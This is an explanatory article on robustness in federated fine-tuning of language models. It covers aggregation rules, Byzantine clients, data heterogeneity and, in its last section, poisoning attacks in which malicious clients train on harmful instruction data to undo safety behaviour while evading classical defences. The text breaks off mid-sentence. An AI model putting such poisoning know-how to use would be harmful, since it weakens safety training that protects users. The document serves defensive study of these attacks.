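# Robustness in federated training of large language models, compared with classical federated learning

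## Federated learning, language model fine-tuning, and what robustness means

In federated learning, many parties train one machine-learning model together without pooling their data. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the change to the model's parameters, called an update. A server combines the updates into a new shared model and sends it to the clients, and the cycle repeats. Google researchers introduced the method in 2016 with phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is useful training data and much of it is private.

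More recently, federated learning has spread to large language models. Hospitals, banks and law firms hold text that would improve these models but cannot share it. *Federated Large Language Models* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents federated training as a way to use this private text as good public text runs short.

Federated learning is vulnerable because the server never sees the clients' data, so it cannot check an update against them. An update may be wrong because a machine failed or an attacker controls the client, or it may only look odd because the client's data are unusual. Researchers have spent about a decade developing defences for small models. Language models have other weaknesses. For example, a little further training can undo their safety training, and some prompts can bypass it. It is still partly unclear how much of the older work applies to language models, and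 whether training them federatedly creates problems that neither field had before.

### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm, federated averaging, comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. One round runs as follows:

1. The server picks a random subset $S$ of the clients and sends each of them the current parameters $w_t$.
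2. Each picked client $k$ runs ordinary gradient descent on its own data, often for several passes, and ends with its own parameters $w^k$.
3. The client uploads the result. Its data stay where they are.
4. The server takes a weighted mean, in which each client counts in proportion to its number of training examples $n_k$.

If $\Delta_k = w^k - w_t$ is the update from client $k$, and $n_S$ is the number of examples that the picked clients hold between them, the new model is

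$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S} \frac{n_k}{n_S}\,\Delta_k .$$

Averaging the clients' whole models gives the same result, because the weights add up to one. With two clients that hold 300 and 100 examples, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The server has to rely on the $n_k$ each client reports, so a client that overstates its number of examples gains influence.

The local training in step 2 is meant to reduce communication. McMahan and colleagues assumed that phones would upload at 1 MB per second or less and take part only while charging on wi-fi, so they wanted to get as much training as possible out of each round. In their largest experiment, a model learned to predict the next word in social network posts. The clients were more than 500,000 people who had written such posts, and 200 of them took part in each round. Federated averaging reached 10.5% accuracy in 35 rounds, while a version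 in which each client sent a single gradient per round needed 820.

Averaging the parameters of neural networks can work if the networks started from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two digit-recognition networks gave a bad result when they had started from different random parameters, but a lower loss on the full training set than either original network when they had started from the same ones. Federated averaging starts all participating clients from the same parameters in every round, although very long local training can still make it stall or diverge. The same paper lists clients that drop out or send corrupted updates among the practical problems of a real system, but does not address them.

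### What changes with a language model

The networks in those experiments had between 199,210 and 4,950,544 parameters. *OpenFedLLM* (2024), an early framework for federated language model training, starts from Llama2-7B, which has about 7 billion. At two bytes per parameter, one full update of Llama2-7B is 14 GB, and a phone on the 1 MB per second connection would need almost four hours to upload it. At four bytes per parameter, an update of the largest network in the 2016 experiments would take about 20 seconds.

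Few clients could train such a model from scratch. Federated work on language models therefore concentrates, as Jiang and colleagues explain, on fine-tuning, which is further training of a model that somebody else has pretrained on general text. This can work well in a narrow field. For example, in the *OpenFedLLM* experiments, Llama2-7B outperformed GPT-4, one of the strongest general models of the time, after federated training on a financial dataset. The clients are usually organisations with graphics processors instead of half a million phones, so they are fewer and larger than in the classical setting. That may change, since Oh and Bui (2026), in *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models*, see federated personalization moving toward large client populations.

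Most clients also avoid training the full set of weights. The usual substitute is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed for fine-tuning in general. A language model consists largely of big matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix $W_0$ frozen and learns a change to it as the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + s\,BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{m \times r},\quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times n},$$

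where the rank $r$ is much smaller than $m$ and $n$, and $s$ is a fixed scaling factor. As *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) describes the default set-up, $B$ starts at zero and $A$ at random values. The product is then zero, and fine-tuning begins from exactly the pretrained model.

A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 8, LoRA trains 4096 × 8 entries in $B$ and 8 × 4096 in $A$, for a total of 65,536, or 1/256 of the original number. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues say LoRA can cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* notes that LoRA often performs worse than full fine-tuning but tends to preserve more of the model's existing knowledge.

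LoRA brings the amount of data sent when fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model into the range of classical federated learning. Llama2-7B has 32 layers of width 4096, so a rank-8 change to two square matrices in each layer takes 64 × 65,536 = 4,194,304 numbers. This is slightly fewer than the number of parameters in the largest network from the 2016 federated learning experiments.

The likeness is limited, because those four million parameters change the behaviour of a far larger model. Oh and Bui note that a small set of added parameters can alter safety behaviour encoded in the frozen weights. They also describe the simplest round in this setting, in which each client trains its added parameters against the same frozen model and the server takes their plain mean. Averaging is itself a problem when the added parameters are two factors and only their product matters.

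### Byzantine clients and robust aggregation

A Byzantine client is one that may send anything, through malice or fault. The name comes from a 1982 paper on distributed computing, "The Byzantine Generals Problem". All other clients are honest, meaning that they follow the algorithm, whatever their data look like. Analyses usually assume the worst case. Gupta, Honsell and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning*: at most $f$ of the $n$ clients are Byzantine, the server does not know which, and the Byzantine clients collude, know the algorithm and read every message between the server and the honest clients.

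Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single Byzantine client can make any fixed weighted average equal any value it chooses. For a plain average, the client subtracts the other clients' updates from the total it needs and sends the difference. Suppose each update is a single number and four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, which sum to 4. A fifth client that wants the average to be −3 needs a total of −15, so it sends −19.

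Even a crude attack can badly distort the mean. If the fifth client sends 100, the mean of the five numbers is 20.8, which is far from every value sent, while the median is 1.0. A robust aggregation rule replaces the mean and, like the median here, limits how far a minority of Byzantine clients can move the result. There are several such rules because real updates are vectors with millions of entries and have no single obvious median.

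To compute the **trimmed mean**, the server sorts the $n$ values for each coordinate, discards the $f$ largest and the $f$ smallest, and averages the rest. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analyses this rule and the coordinate-wise median. In the example, with $f=1$, the server drops 0.9 and 100 and gets 1.033. The result would be the same if the attacker sent 1.1 or a billion, because once the attacker's value reaches the edge of the honest range, moving it further out has no effect.

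The **geometric median** is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Minimizing the total squared distance would give the mean instead. In one dimension, the geometric median is the ordinary median. Each update pulls it toward itself with the same force, however far away the update is. It has no closed formula, so the server approximates it by repeatedly taking a weighted average of the updates, giving smaller weights to those farther from the current estimate.

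**Krum.** Blanchard and colleagues designed Krum to select one of the updates that clients sent. It scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours and picks the update with the lowest score. If the score included distances to all the other updates, two cooperating Byzantine clients could defeat it, because one could send a huge update to drag the centre away and the other could send a vector at the displaced centre. Krum's guarantee requires $2f+2 < n$. In the example, where each score uses two neighbours, the two updates at 1.0 score 0.01, those at 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.02, and the one at 100 scores about 19,582.

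Krum uses only one client's update in each round, which wastes the other clients' work. Practitioners mostly prefer MultiKrum, which averages the several updates with the lowest scores.

### A formal measure of robustness

All these rules cope with the value 100. To compare them in general, theorists needed a definition, and the one now in common use comes from Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*. An aggregation rule $F$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for any vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and every subset $S$ of $n-f$ of them,

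$$\bigl\| F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S \bigr\|^2 \;\le\; \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S} \bigl\| x_i - \bar{x}_S \bigr\|^2 ,$$

where $\bar{x}_S$ is the mean of the vectors in $S$. Read $S$ as the honest clients. The left side is the squared error, the distance between what the server computes and the honest mean it would like to have. The sum on the right is the spread of the honest updates around their mean. The error may be at most $\kappa$ times that spread, whatever the Byzantine clients send. The inequality has to hold for every possible $S$ because the server does not know which clients are honest.

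In the example, the honest mean is 1.0 and the honest spread is 0.005. The trimmed mean is off by 0.033, a squared error of 0.0011, or 0.22 times the spread. The plain mean is off by 19.8, a squared error about 78,000 times the spread, and the attacker can make this ratio arbitrarily high by sending a larger number. No finite $\kappa$ bounds the ratio for the plain mean, which is the precise sense in which it is not robust.

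Allouah and colleagues proved a value of $\kappa$ for each common rule and a lower bound on $\kappa$ that holds for every rule. The last two columns of the table below give both for one Byzantine client among 5 and among 20.

| Rule | Proven $\kappa$ | $n=5$, $f=1$ | $n=20$, $f=1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trimmed mean | $\frac{6f}{n-2f}\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$ | 2.67 | 0.35 |
| Geometric median | $4\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)^2$ | 7.11 | 4.46 |
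| Krum | $6\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$ | 8.00 | 6.33 |
| Floor for any rule | $\frac{f}{n-2f}$ | 0.33 | 0.06 |

As the Byzantine share shrinks, the bound for the trimmed mean shrinks with it, while the bounds for Krum and the geometric median level off at 6 and 4. These worst-case guarantees are a poor guide to a typical round, and they are not always tight. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) defined the smallest $\kappa$ that works for a given rule and tightened the bound for Krum (from 8.00 to 7.77 in the five-client case). They also gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, nine years after Blanchard and colleagues proposed it. Its bound in the five-client case is 4.43 when it averages $n-f$ updates.

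The definition has two limitations. First, it measures error relative to the spread of the honest updates, so the guarantee weakens as honest clients differ more, and Allouah and colleagues show that some of the resulting error remains however long training runs. Second, it measures distance between parameter vectors, which does not reliably predict how a language model will behave. Two aggregates could be equally far from the honest mean, with one containing harmless noise and the other a backdoor, a learned response to some trigger in the input.

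### Robust against what?

So far, "robust" has meant tolerant of bad clients. Much of the literature uses the word differently, so two papers that both report a robust method may address entirely different problems.

McMahan and colleagues called federated averaging robust in 2016, meaning that it could handle data that differed between clients. In one test, all the clients were honest, but most had images of only two digits each. Training still reached 99% accuracy, though in one configuration it took 229 rounds, compared with 20 for evenly mixed data. Jiang and colleagues use "robust" similarly, but also apply it to differences in clients' hardware and tasks.

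Robustness can also concern the inputs that the finished model receives. *Robust Federated Learning* (2020) deals with affine distribution shifts, in which a linear transformation and an offset distort the inputs, and reports accuracy up to 54% better than federated averaging on a standard image dataset. For language models, the concern is text that someone has altered to cause a mistake, or text unlike anything in training. *FedEAT* (Pang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by, for example, adding the words "and false is not true" to a favourable film review and checking whether the model still classified it as positive.

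A defence against one of these problems may not help with another. For example, Krum does not protect against a hostile prompt, because the prompt arrives after training, and training on distorted inputs does not stop a client from sending 100.

*FedEAT* shows how easily the different meanings of robustness can be confused. The method combines training on perturbed inputs at the clients with the geometric median at the server. The geometric median is a defence against bad clients, but the experiments describe none. Pang and colleagues instead measured the share of correct answers that became wrong when the text was altered, where lower is better. The geometric median alone lowered the average share from 0.176 to 0.169 for one model but raised it from 0.150 to 0.170 for another. They read the results as confirmation that robust aggregation still works for federated language models. Small changes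 in opposite directions are weak support for that conclusion, and even large improvements on this measure would not show that the method resists malicious clients.

In *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026) define robustness as the ability to stay unaffected by threats, or to recover from them automatically, while performing reliably. They criticize earlier surveys for each focusing on one dominant angle, such as security or differences in data between clients. Their own definition also covers the theft of private information. That breadth suits a survey, but when judging a particular method, it is more useful to ask what the method tolerates and how much of it.

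### Two lists of what is new

Two publications from 2025 try to say which robustness problems federated language models inherit and which are new, and they disagree.

Pang and colleagues (February 2025) consider malicious attacks, data that differs across clients, and errors and outliers to be challenges inherited from classical federated learning. They name three new ones: aligning updates across clients, clients' limited computing power, and the trade-off between compression (sending fewer numbers or fewer bits) and robustness. They write that these arise from combining federated learning with large language models, "particularly in high-dimensional parameter spaces".

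In a May 2025 survey, Jiang and colleagues equate robustness with coping with heterogeneity in clients' resources, data and tasks. They say that differences in resources and data already troubled classical federated learning and get worse with large models, while differences in tasks are new. Because a language model can perform many tasks, one client may train it for translation while another trains it for classification, and their updates then conflict. The survey covers malicious clients separately, under security. They suggest there that some attacks are harder because text consists of discrete symbols, so an eavesdropper has more trouble reconstructing it from gradients and a poisoner needs a more elaborate strategy.

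| Problem | Pang and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unlike data | inherited | inherited, now worse |
| Malicious clients | inherited | a matter of security |
| Weak client hardware | new | inherited, now worse |
| Unlike tasks | not listed | new |
| Alignment of updates | new | not a category |
| Compression against robustness | new | not a category |

The papers disagree most clearly about client hardware. Jiang and colleagues seem to have the stronger case, since McMahan and colleagues were already designing around slow phone connections in 2016, although a phone that could easily train a five-million-parameter network cannot train a seven-billion-parameter one. The trade-off between compression and robustness is also older than the word "new" suggests. Gupta and colleagues cite attempts to combine compression with robustness from 2018 onward, and their own tests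 use image classifiers.

A 2026 taxonomy by Oh and Bui divides the field differently. They describe six "silent failures", including the slow erosion of safety training over many rounds. In all six, the privacy rules of federated learning keep the server from seeing the clients' outputs, so a model can get worse in ways that the usual performance measures miss. Oh and Bui support their account with an argument and a review of twelve benchmarks, but they do not demonstrate the failures in a running system.

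The 2025 list from Pang and colleagues has even less evidence behind it. *FedEAT* covers the three new challenges in one short paragraph without defining the alignment of updates, and none of its experiments varies that alignment, the compression or the clients' hardware. The wider field has not filled the gap either. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) finds that most work on federated language models prioritizes performance and efficiency, and that systematic studies of malicious clients remain limited. Determining whether a problem is new requires an experiment or a system that isolates it, and a classical counterpart for comparison.

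## When honest clients hold different data and tasks

Both 2025 lists include differences between clients' data among the problems that federated language models inherit from classical federated learning, where the literature on them is large. These differences can spoil training even when every client is honest, and they also make it harder to defend against dishonest clients.

### Client drift

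When clients train locally on different data, each moves toward the parameters that are best for its own data. *SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2019) calls this client drift. The averaged model therefore moves toward the average of the clients' separate optima, which is usually not the point with the lowest average loss.

Suppose two clients train a model with a single parameter $x$. The first client's loss is $x^2$ and the second's is $4(x-10)^2$, so their optima are 0 and 10. If both clients reach their optima in every round, the server always averages 0 and 10 to get 5, where the average loss is 62.5. The lowest possible average loss is 40, at $x=8$, because the second client's loss is steeper. Very short local training would bring the model close to 8 but would take many more rounds.

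Drift comes from disagreement between the clients' gradients, and it occurs even when all clients take part and compute exact gradients. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that for some loss functions, the error after $R$ rounds under these conditions is at least proportional to $G^2/R^2$, where $G$ measures the disagreement. In their remedy, SCAFFOLD, each client keeps an estimate of the gradient on its own data, and the server keeps the average of these estimates. The client corrects every local step by the difference between the average and its own estimate. It has to store its estimate between rounds and send a second vector of the same length as the update.

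Correcting the drift would bring the two clients to 8, where the first client has a loss of 64, compared with 0 if it had trained alone. This second harm arises because the clients' best models differ. It is not an optimization error, since 8 is the best shared model.

### Why removing outliers hurts honest clients

Robust aggregation rules limit the influence of updates that lie far from the rest, but an honest client with unusual data also sends such updates. Suppose four honest clients send 0, 0, 0 and 4, so their mean is 1, and a Byzantine client copies the majority and sends 0. The trimmed mean discards the 4 and one of the zeros and returns 0. The median, the geometric median and Krum also return 0.

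A more sophisticated rule would not help. The server receives four zeros and a 4, and it cannot tell whether the client that sent 4 is Byzantine. If it is, the honest updates have no spread, and the definition of $(f,\kappa)$-robustness allows no error. Every robust rule must therefore return 0 whenever it receives these values. If the 4 was instead honest, the attacker sent 0, as three of the honest clients did. The squared error is then 1 and the honest spread is 3, which gives a ratio of 0.33, the floor for one Byzantine client among five in the earlier table.

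### The limit on Byzantine clients

To say how many Byzantine clients a system can tolerate, theorists need a measure of how much the honest ones disagree. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, used a condition called $(G,B)$-gradient dissimilarity. It requires that, for all parameters $\theta$,

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}}\bigl\|\nabla L_i(\theta)-\nabla L_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta)\bigr\|^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\,\bigl\|\nabla L_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta)\bigr\|^2 ,$$

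where $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of honest clients, $\nabla L_i$ is the gradient of client $i$ and $\nabla L_{\mathcal{H}}$ is the average honest gradient. The left side is the spread of the honest gradients. $G$ bounds the disagreement that remains when the average gradient is zero and training has nowhere left to go. $B$ bounds how fast the disagreement can grow as the average gradient grows. Karimireddy and colleagues had used an earlier version, in which $B^2$ is larger by one, and Gupta and colleagues describe the condition as standard in 2026.

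Earlier analyses of Byzantine clients mostly used $G$ alone to bound the spread of honest clients' gradients, which excludes even simple problems. If one client has the loss $\theta^2/2$ and another has a constant loss, their gradients are $\theta$ and 0, and the spread is $\theta^2/4$. No fixed $G$ bounds this spread for every $\theta$. But the square of the average gradient is also $\theta^2/4$, so $G=0$ and $B=1$ fit exactly.

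Under this condition, no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error unless

$$n > (2+B^2)\,f .$$

With 20 clients and $B^2=0$, this means $20 > 2f$, so the system can tolerate at most 9 Byzantine clients. With $B^2=2$, it means $20 > 4f$, so the maximum is 4. Even below the limit, the remaining error is at least proportional to $G^2$ times $f/(n-(2+B^2)f)$. The table gives this fraction for 20 clients.

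| Byzantine clients | $B^2=0$ | $B^2=2$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.50 | no guarantee |
| 9 | 4.50 | no guarantee |

The proof uses the same ambiguity as the example with the 4. Either of two groups of clients could be the Byzantine one, and the proof shows that any model the server picks is bad in at least one of the two cases.

*Robust Distributed Learning* also includes an experiment with ten honest clients, each holding images of a single handwritten digit. The Byzantine clients reversed the sign of their gradients. When more than a quarter of the clients were Byzantine, training failed under all four robust rules tested, although older theory allowed up to one half. A limit of one quarter corresponds to $B^2=2$. This result is expected from the theorem, but testing four rules can't establish that every rule would fail.

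### Nearest-neighbour mixing

*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah et al.) proposed the standard remedy, which adds a step before aggregation. The server replaces each update with the average of its $n-f$ nearest neighbours, counting the update itself, and then applies an ordinary robust rule. Suppose the honest clients send 0, 2, 4 and 6, and a Byzantine client sends 100. After mixing, all four honest values become 3 and the Byzantine value becomes 28. The median is then 3, which equals the honest mean, whereas the median without mixing is 4. Mixing pulls the honest updates together, so the robust rule is less likely to discard one or pick an unrepresentative one. Neither mixing nor any other rule can protect the client that sent 4 in the earlier example.

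If a rule has coefficient $\kappa$ and $f$ of the $n$ clients are Byzantine, the proven coefficient after mixing is at most $\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1)$. For Krum, the proven coefficient falls from 6.33 to 3.09 with one Byzantine client in 20, and from 6.06 to 0.57 with one in 100. For the trimmed mean with one in 20, the bound gets worse, from 0.35 to 0.57, although mixing helped the trimmed mean a lot in practice.

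Allouah and colleagues tested mixing on handwritten digits, with 17 clients, 4 of them Byzantine, and five kinds of attack. They made the clients' data differ in the usual way, by drawing each client's class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution. Its parameter $\alpha$ controls the skew. At $\alpha=10$ the clients have similar proportions, and at $\alpha=0.1$ most have examples from only a few classes. At $\alpha=0.1$, mixing raised the trimmed mean's accuracy under its worst attack from 27% to 79%, and Krum's from 10% to 70%. Both remained well below the 98% reached by ordinary training without Byzantine clients. Mixing also lowered the geometric median's accuracy under one attack, from 92% to 81%, although it improved that rule's worst-case accuracy.

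The server has to compare every pair of updates, so its work grows with the square of the number of clients. The same is true of Krum, while the work for the coordinate-wise median grows only linearly. The server also needs a value for $f$, which it can only guess. The guarantees fall well short of the theoretical limit because the convergence proof in *Robust Distributed Learning* requires $\kappa B^2 < 1$. For Krum with mixing and one Byzantine client in 20, $B^2$ must therefore be below about 0.32, while the theoretical limit allows any value below 18.

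### Skewed data and unfamiliar text

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of how differences between clients' data harm language models, in *The Risk of Federated Learning to Skew Fine-Tuning Features*. Using only honest clients, they fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a 2019 model with about 125 million parameters, to label Amazon product reviews as positive, negative or neutral. They varied how much the mix of labels differed between clients, then tested the finished model on Amazon reviews and on three sets of text from elsewhere: adversarially collected sentences (DynaSent), tweets (SemEval) and film reviews (SST). The table shows accuracy in percent.

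| Training | Amazon | DynaSent | SemEval | SST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All weights, $\alpha=10$ | 89.6 | 41.8 | 50.9 | 72.3 |
| All weights, $\alpha=0.1$ | 90.8 | 37.9 | 40.4 | 60.0 |
| LoRA, $\alpha=10$ | 89.5 | 42.0 | 49.1 | 72.2 |
| LoRA, $\alpha=0.1$ | 86.8 | 33.5 | 36.6 | 43.2 |

With full fine-tuning, the skew did not lower the score on Amazon reviews but lowered it by 12 points on film reviews. Testing only on data like the training data would have missed this drop. LoRA did worse, and part of its loss may come from how the server averages LoRA factors. The number of trained parameters does not explain the difference, because a method that trains only the model's bias terms, which is even fewer parameters than LoRA trains, scored 60.2% on film reviews at the same skew.

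Prefix tuning and adapters, two other methods that train small added modules, had identical scores on all four datasets at $\alpha=0.1$, including 33.3% on DynaSent, which is chance for three classes. Both models probably gave every text the same label. Their 84.4% on Amazon would then be the share of the most common label, and LoRA's 86.8% would be only 2.4 points above it. At this skew, some of what Du and colleagues describe as lost robustness may be failed training.

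The paper compares degrees of data skew, so it measures the harm from differences between clients' data, although its title suggests that it measures the harm from federated learning itself. It also tests only one small classifier.

Later tests used more varied models but mostly returned to familiar data. In *Resource-Efficient Federated Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Data* (2025), plain federated LoRA lost 4.9% of its accuracy at recognizing duplicate questions when clients' data went from similar to very different, and four methods designed for varied clients lost 2.7% to 3.7%. *Personalized Federated Fine-tuning for Heterogeneous Data* (2025) reports a larger effect under very high skew, where a single shared LoRA module scored 13.87% below a method that also gives each client its own module. In *Federated Sketching LoRA* (2025), every method tested got worse at commonsense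 reasoning as $\alpha$ fell from 1 to 0.1.

### Clients with different tasks

The clients in all these experiments had the same task. *FedALT* (2025) gave clients different tasks, and some did worse with federated averaging than by training alone.

Salehi, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Task Mixtures to Specialized Experts*, measured how this depends on the mix of tasks. They divided six English tasks, including judging grammar and answering yes-or-no questions, among 12 clients. At one extreme each client had a single task, and at the other each had nearly equal shares of all six. They used DistilRoBERTa, a smaller version of RoBERTa, and tested each client on its own mix. The accuracies below are calculated from the differences they report.

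| Training | One task each | $\alpha=0.1$ | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=1$ | Near-equal mix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each client alone | 75.8 | 73.8 | 69.3 | 68.6 | 64.6 |
| Federated averaging | 61.0 | 68.6 | 69.1 | 71.5 | 70.1 |
| Pooled data, by task | 75.8 | 75.2 | 75.0 | 75.6 | 76.1 |

Clients that each held a single task lost about 15 points by joining the federation, while those with similar task mixes gained more than 5. Near $\alpha=0.5$, joining neither helped nor hurt.

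Their theory helps to explain the performance loss. Under squared loss, and if all tasks use the same frozen features in the same way, the best model for a client with several tasks is the weighted average of the best models for each task. Averaging the models of single-task clients therefore gives the best model for a client with all the tasks in equal shares, but no client has that mix. In this simplified setting, the entire performance loss comes from the compromise between tasks. There is no drift to correct, so a method like SCAFFOLD could not remove the loss.

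Salehi and colleagues instead recover a separate module for each task and let the model select among them for each input. Their method beat training alone in all five settings, by 0.65 to 5.33 points. It requires the server to have labelled public examples of every task (1,000 each by default), which private federations may lack.

Differences between clients did much less harm in a test with a generative model. *Task-Centric Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Talasso, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) gave each of eight clients one of four tasks: detecting paraphrases, turning structured data into text, summarizing dialogues or summarizing news. The clients fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, and its output was scored by word overlap with a reference answer. On the clients' own tasks, federated averaging scored 0.546 and local training 0.553, a difference within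 the variation between runs. When every client was tested on all four tasks, averaging scored 0.570 and local training only 0.255.

The apparent conflict with the result on film reviews arises because "unfamiliar" means different things in the two tests. The tasks that were new to one Llama client were familiar to others, so the averaged model had learned them, whereas no client in the RoBERTa federation had trained on film reviews. Federated averaging can spread what some clients have learned, but that is little evidence of how the model will handle text that none of them has seen.

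Giving clients different tasks lowered the score by 15 points in one study and by almost nothing in the other. It is unclear why, because the models, tasks and scores all differ. One plausible reason is that the Llama model received instructions that identify the task, so a single set of weights can handle each task differently. Neither study included translation or code, which might conflict more.

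Some newer models use a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Separate experts could keep tasks apart, but averaging can weaken this separation. *Task-Aware Federated Fine-Tuning for MoE-based Large Language Models* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems. If one client mainly changes one expert and a second client mainly changes another, plain averaging dilutes both specializations. If both clients use the same expert for different tasks, their updates may change it in opposite directions. The paper's method groups clients by how often their data activate each expert, and averages within groups first.

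### What pretraining changes

The best evidence against the concern about clients holding different data predates most federated work on large language models. *Where to Begin?* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared 15 federated training methods on two image datasets and two text datasets, starting from either random or pretrained weights. The text model was DistilGPT2, a small generative language model. Starting from pretrained weights considerably narrowed the gap in results between similar and dissimilar client data. In the image tests, it also let clients train locally for longer without hurting the result.

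They offer two explanations. First, in an image model, pretraining aligned the clients' updates, which were almost at right angles to each other when training started from random weights. Second, pretraining made the loss surface less sharply curved at the start of training. It lowered the highest curvature from 4,843 to 662 on one image dataset, but only from 185 to 151 on text from the programming forum Stack Overflow.

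Larger pretrained models may cope better when clients hold different data. *FedYolo* (2023) found this for transformers in image tests, and *FedSODA* (2025) reports only a slight drop under skewed labels for its own method on three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. These results count against the view of Jiang and colleagues, who argue that differences in client data harm language models more than classical models because language models are complex and have strong memory. However, *TCT* (2022) found that such differences still harmed federated averaging when it started from a pretrained image model.

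Federated fine-tuning gets this benefit automatically, but the experiments that found harm also started from pretrained weights. The RoBERTa result fits the finding of Nguyen and colleagues, because accuracy on familiar reviews barely changed under full fine-tuning. But pretraining did not protect accuracy on other text. It also does not make the same model best for every client, as the 15-point loss with single-task clients shows.

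### Is task heterogeneity a new problem?

Mathematically, differences between clients' tasks are a larger form of the heterogeneity problem in classical federated learning. The $(G,B)$ condition compares gradients, regardless of whether they differ because one client has more negative reviews or because it is training a translator. Federated multi-task learning also dates back to at least 2017. Jiang and colleagues are right that the range of tasks is new, since a digit classifier could not be asked to summarize text. But this is a difference in degree, and instructions may help a language model keep tasks apart better than earlier models could.

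The effect on security looks less familiar. The natural remedy for different tasks is to group similar clients and average within each group, but this leaves fewer honest clients to outvote a bad one. Suppose 20 clients divide evenly among five tasks. Each group has four members and can tolerate at most one Byzantine client, even if its honest members agree perfectly. Two Byzantine clients in the same group make up half of it, and no aggregation rule can then give a guarantee. Byzantine clients could also try to choose their group, because the server sorts clients by information that the clients send. The method of Wang and colleagues uses router statistics, and that of Talasso and colleagues uses summaries of the local data. Both methods then take plain averages within each group, which a single Byzantine client can control.

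## Poisoned instruction data, from malicious clients and from honest ones

An honest client with unusual data can look malicious to the server, while a client that trains on harmful data can send an update that looks ordinary. In federated instruction tuning, clients fine-tune a language model on pairs of instructions and responses that the server never sees. A client that wants to make the model less safe can follow the algorithm exactly and train on harmful pairs instead of forging an update. This may be enough because a language model's safety training is fragile.

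### Malicious clients that train on harmful answers

Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) first demonstrated the attack in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B with ten clients, each holding 500 examples. The seven honest clients had conversations between people and chatbots from LMSYS-Chat or WildChat. The three malicious clients had harmful requests paired with answers that comply. These pairs came from BeaverTails, a public dataset for safety research, or from another language model. In each of 100 rounds, the server picked three clients, and each trained LoRA factors for ten steps.

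Afterwards, Ye and colleagues gave the model harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark and measured the percentage of safe replies in two ways. A rule-based test searches each reply for typical refusal phrases. MD-Judge, a language model used as a safety classifier, evaluates the request and the reply together. The table shows the results with LMSYS-Chat as the honest data. Helpfulness is scored out of 10 on ordinary questions.

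| Malicious clients | Safe by rule | Safe by MD-Judge | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82.88 | 66.15 | 4.19 |
| 3 of 10, BeaverTails | 49.81 | 25.96 | 4.14 |
| 3 of 10, generated answers | 43.27 | 11.35 | 4.19 |

The paper's abstract reports a drop in safety of up to 70%, but the largest drop in its main results is 54.8 points, on MD-Judge. Helpfulness barely changed, so server-side tests using only ordinary questions would not have revealed the attack. The attack also worked in a larger federation of 100 clients, 30 of them malicious, where the MD-Judge score fell from 54.62 to 9.42.

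These tests started from the pretrained Llama2-7B, before any safety training, so any cautious behavior it learned came mainly from the honest clients' conversations. The experiment therefore measures how far a minority of clients can cancel what the majority teaches, not how easily clients can undo a model's existing safety training.

### Why the older defences did little

Ye and colleagues tried six defences from classical federated learning: the median, the trimmed mean, Krum, and three methods (DnC, FoolsGold and Residual) that try to detect suspicious updates or reduce their weight. According to the abstract, these recovered at most 4 points of safety, but the main results include gains of up to 5.4 points on MD-Judge and 15 on the rule-based test. Several defences left the model slightly less safe than plain averaging did.

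Ye and colleagues' explanation is that honest and malicious clients both train the model to answer questions directly and in detail, though the malicious clients' questions are harmful. Both kinds of training push the model toward answering and away from refusing, so the updates are similar. To check this, they compared the directions of the ten clients' updates in a federation with five different datasets, two of them harmful. The malicious clients formed no visible cluster, and Krum gave zero weight to two honest clients.

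However, these defences had little chance of working under this experimental design. If a server picks 3 of 10 clients at random and 3 of the 10 are malicious, at least two of those picked will be malicious in about 18% of rounds. No aggregation rule can help in such a round. Krum's guarantee requires $2f+2<n$, so it does not hold with even one malicious client among three. It is therefore unclear how much of the failure comes from the similarity of the updates and how much from having only three clients in a round.

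### A classifier that separates the updates

*Safe-FedLLM* reaches the opposite conclusion about the updates: a simple linear classifier can tell honest ones from malicious ones. The classifier, or probe, looks at the changes in the $B$ factors of the model's first layer. It scales them to unit length to get a vector $\tilde{x}$ and computes

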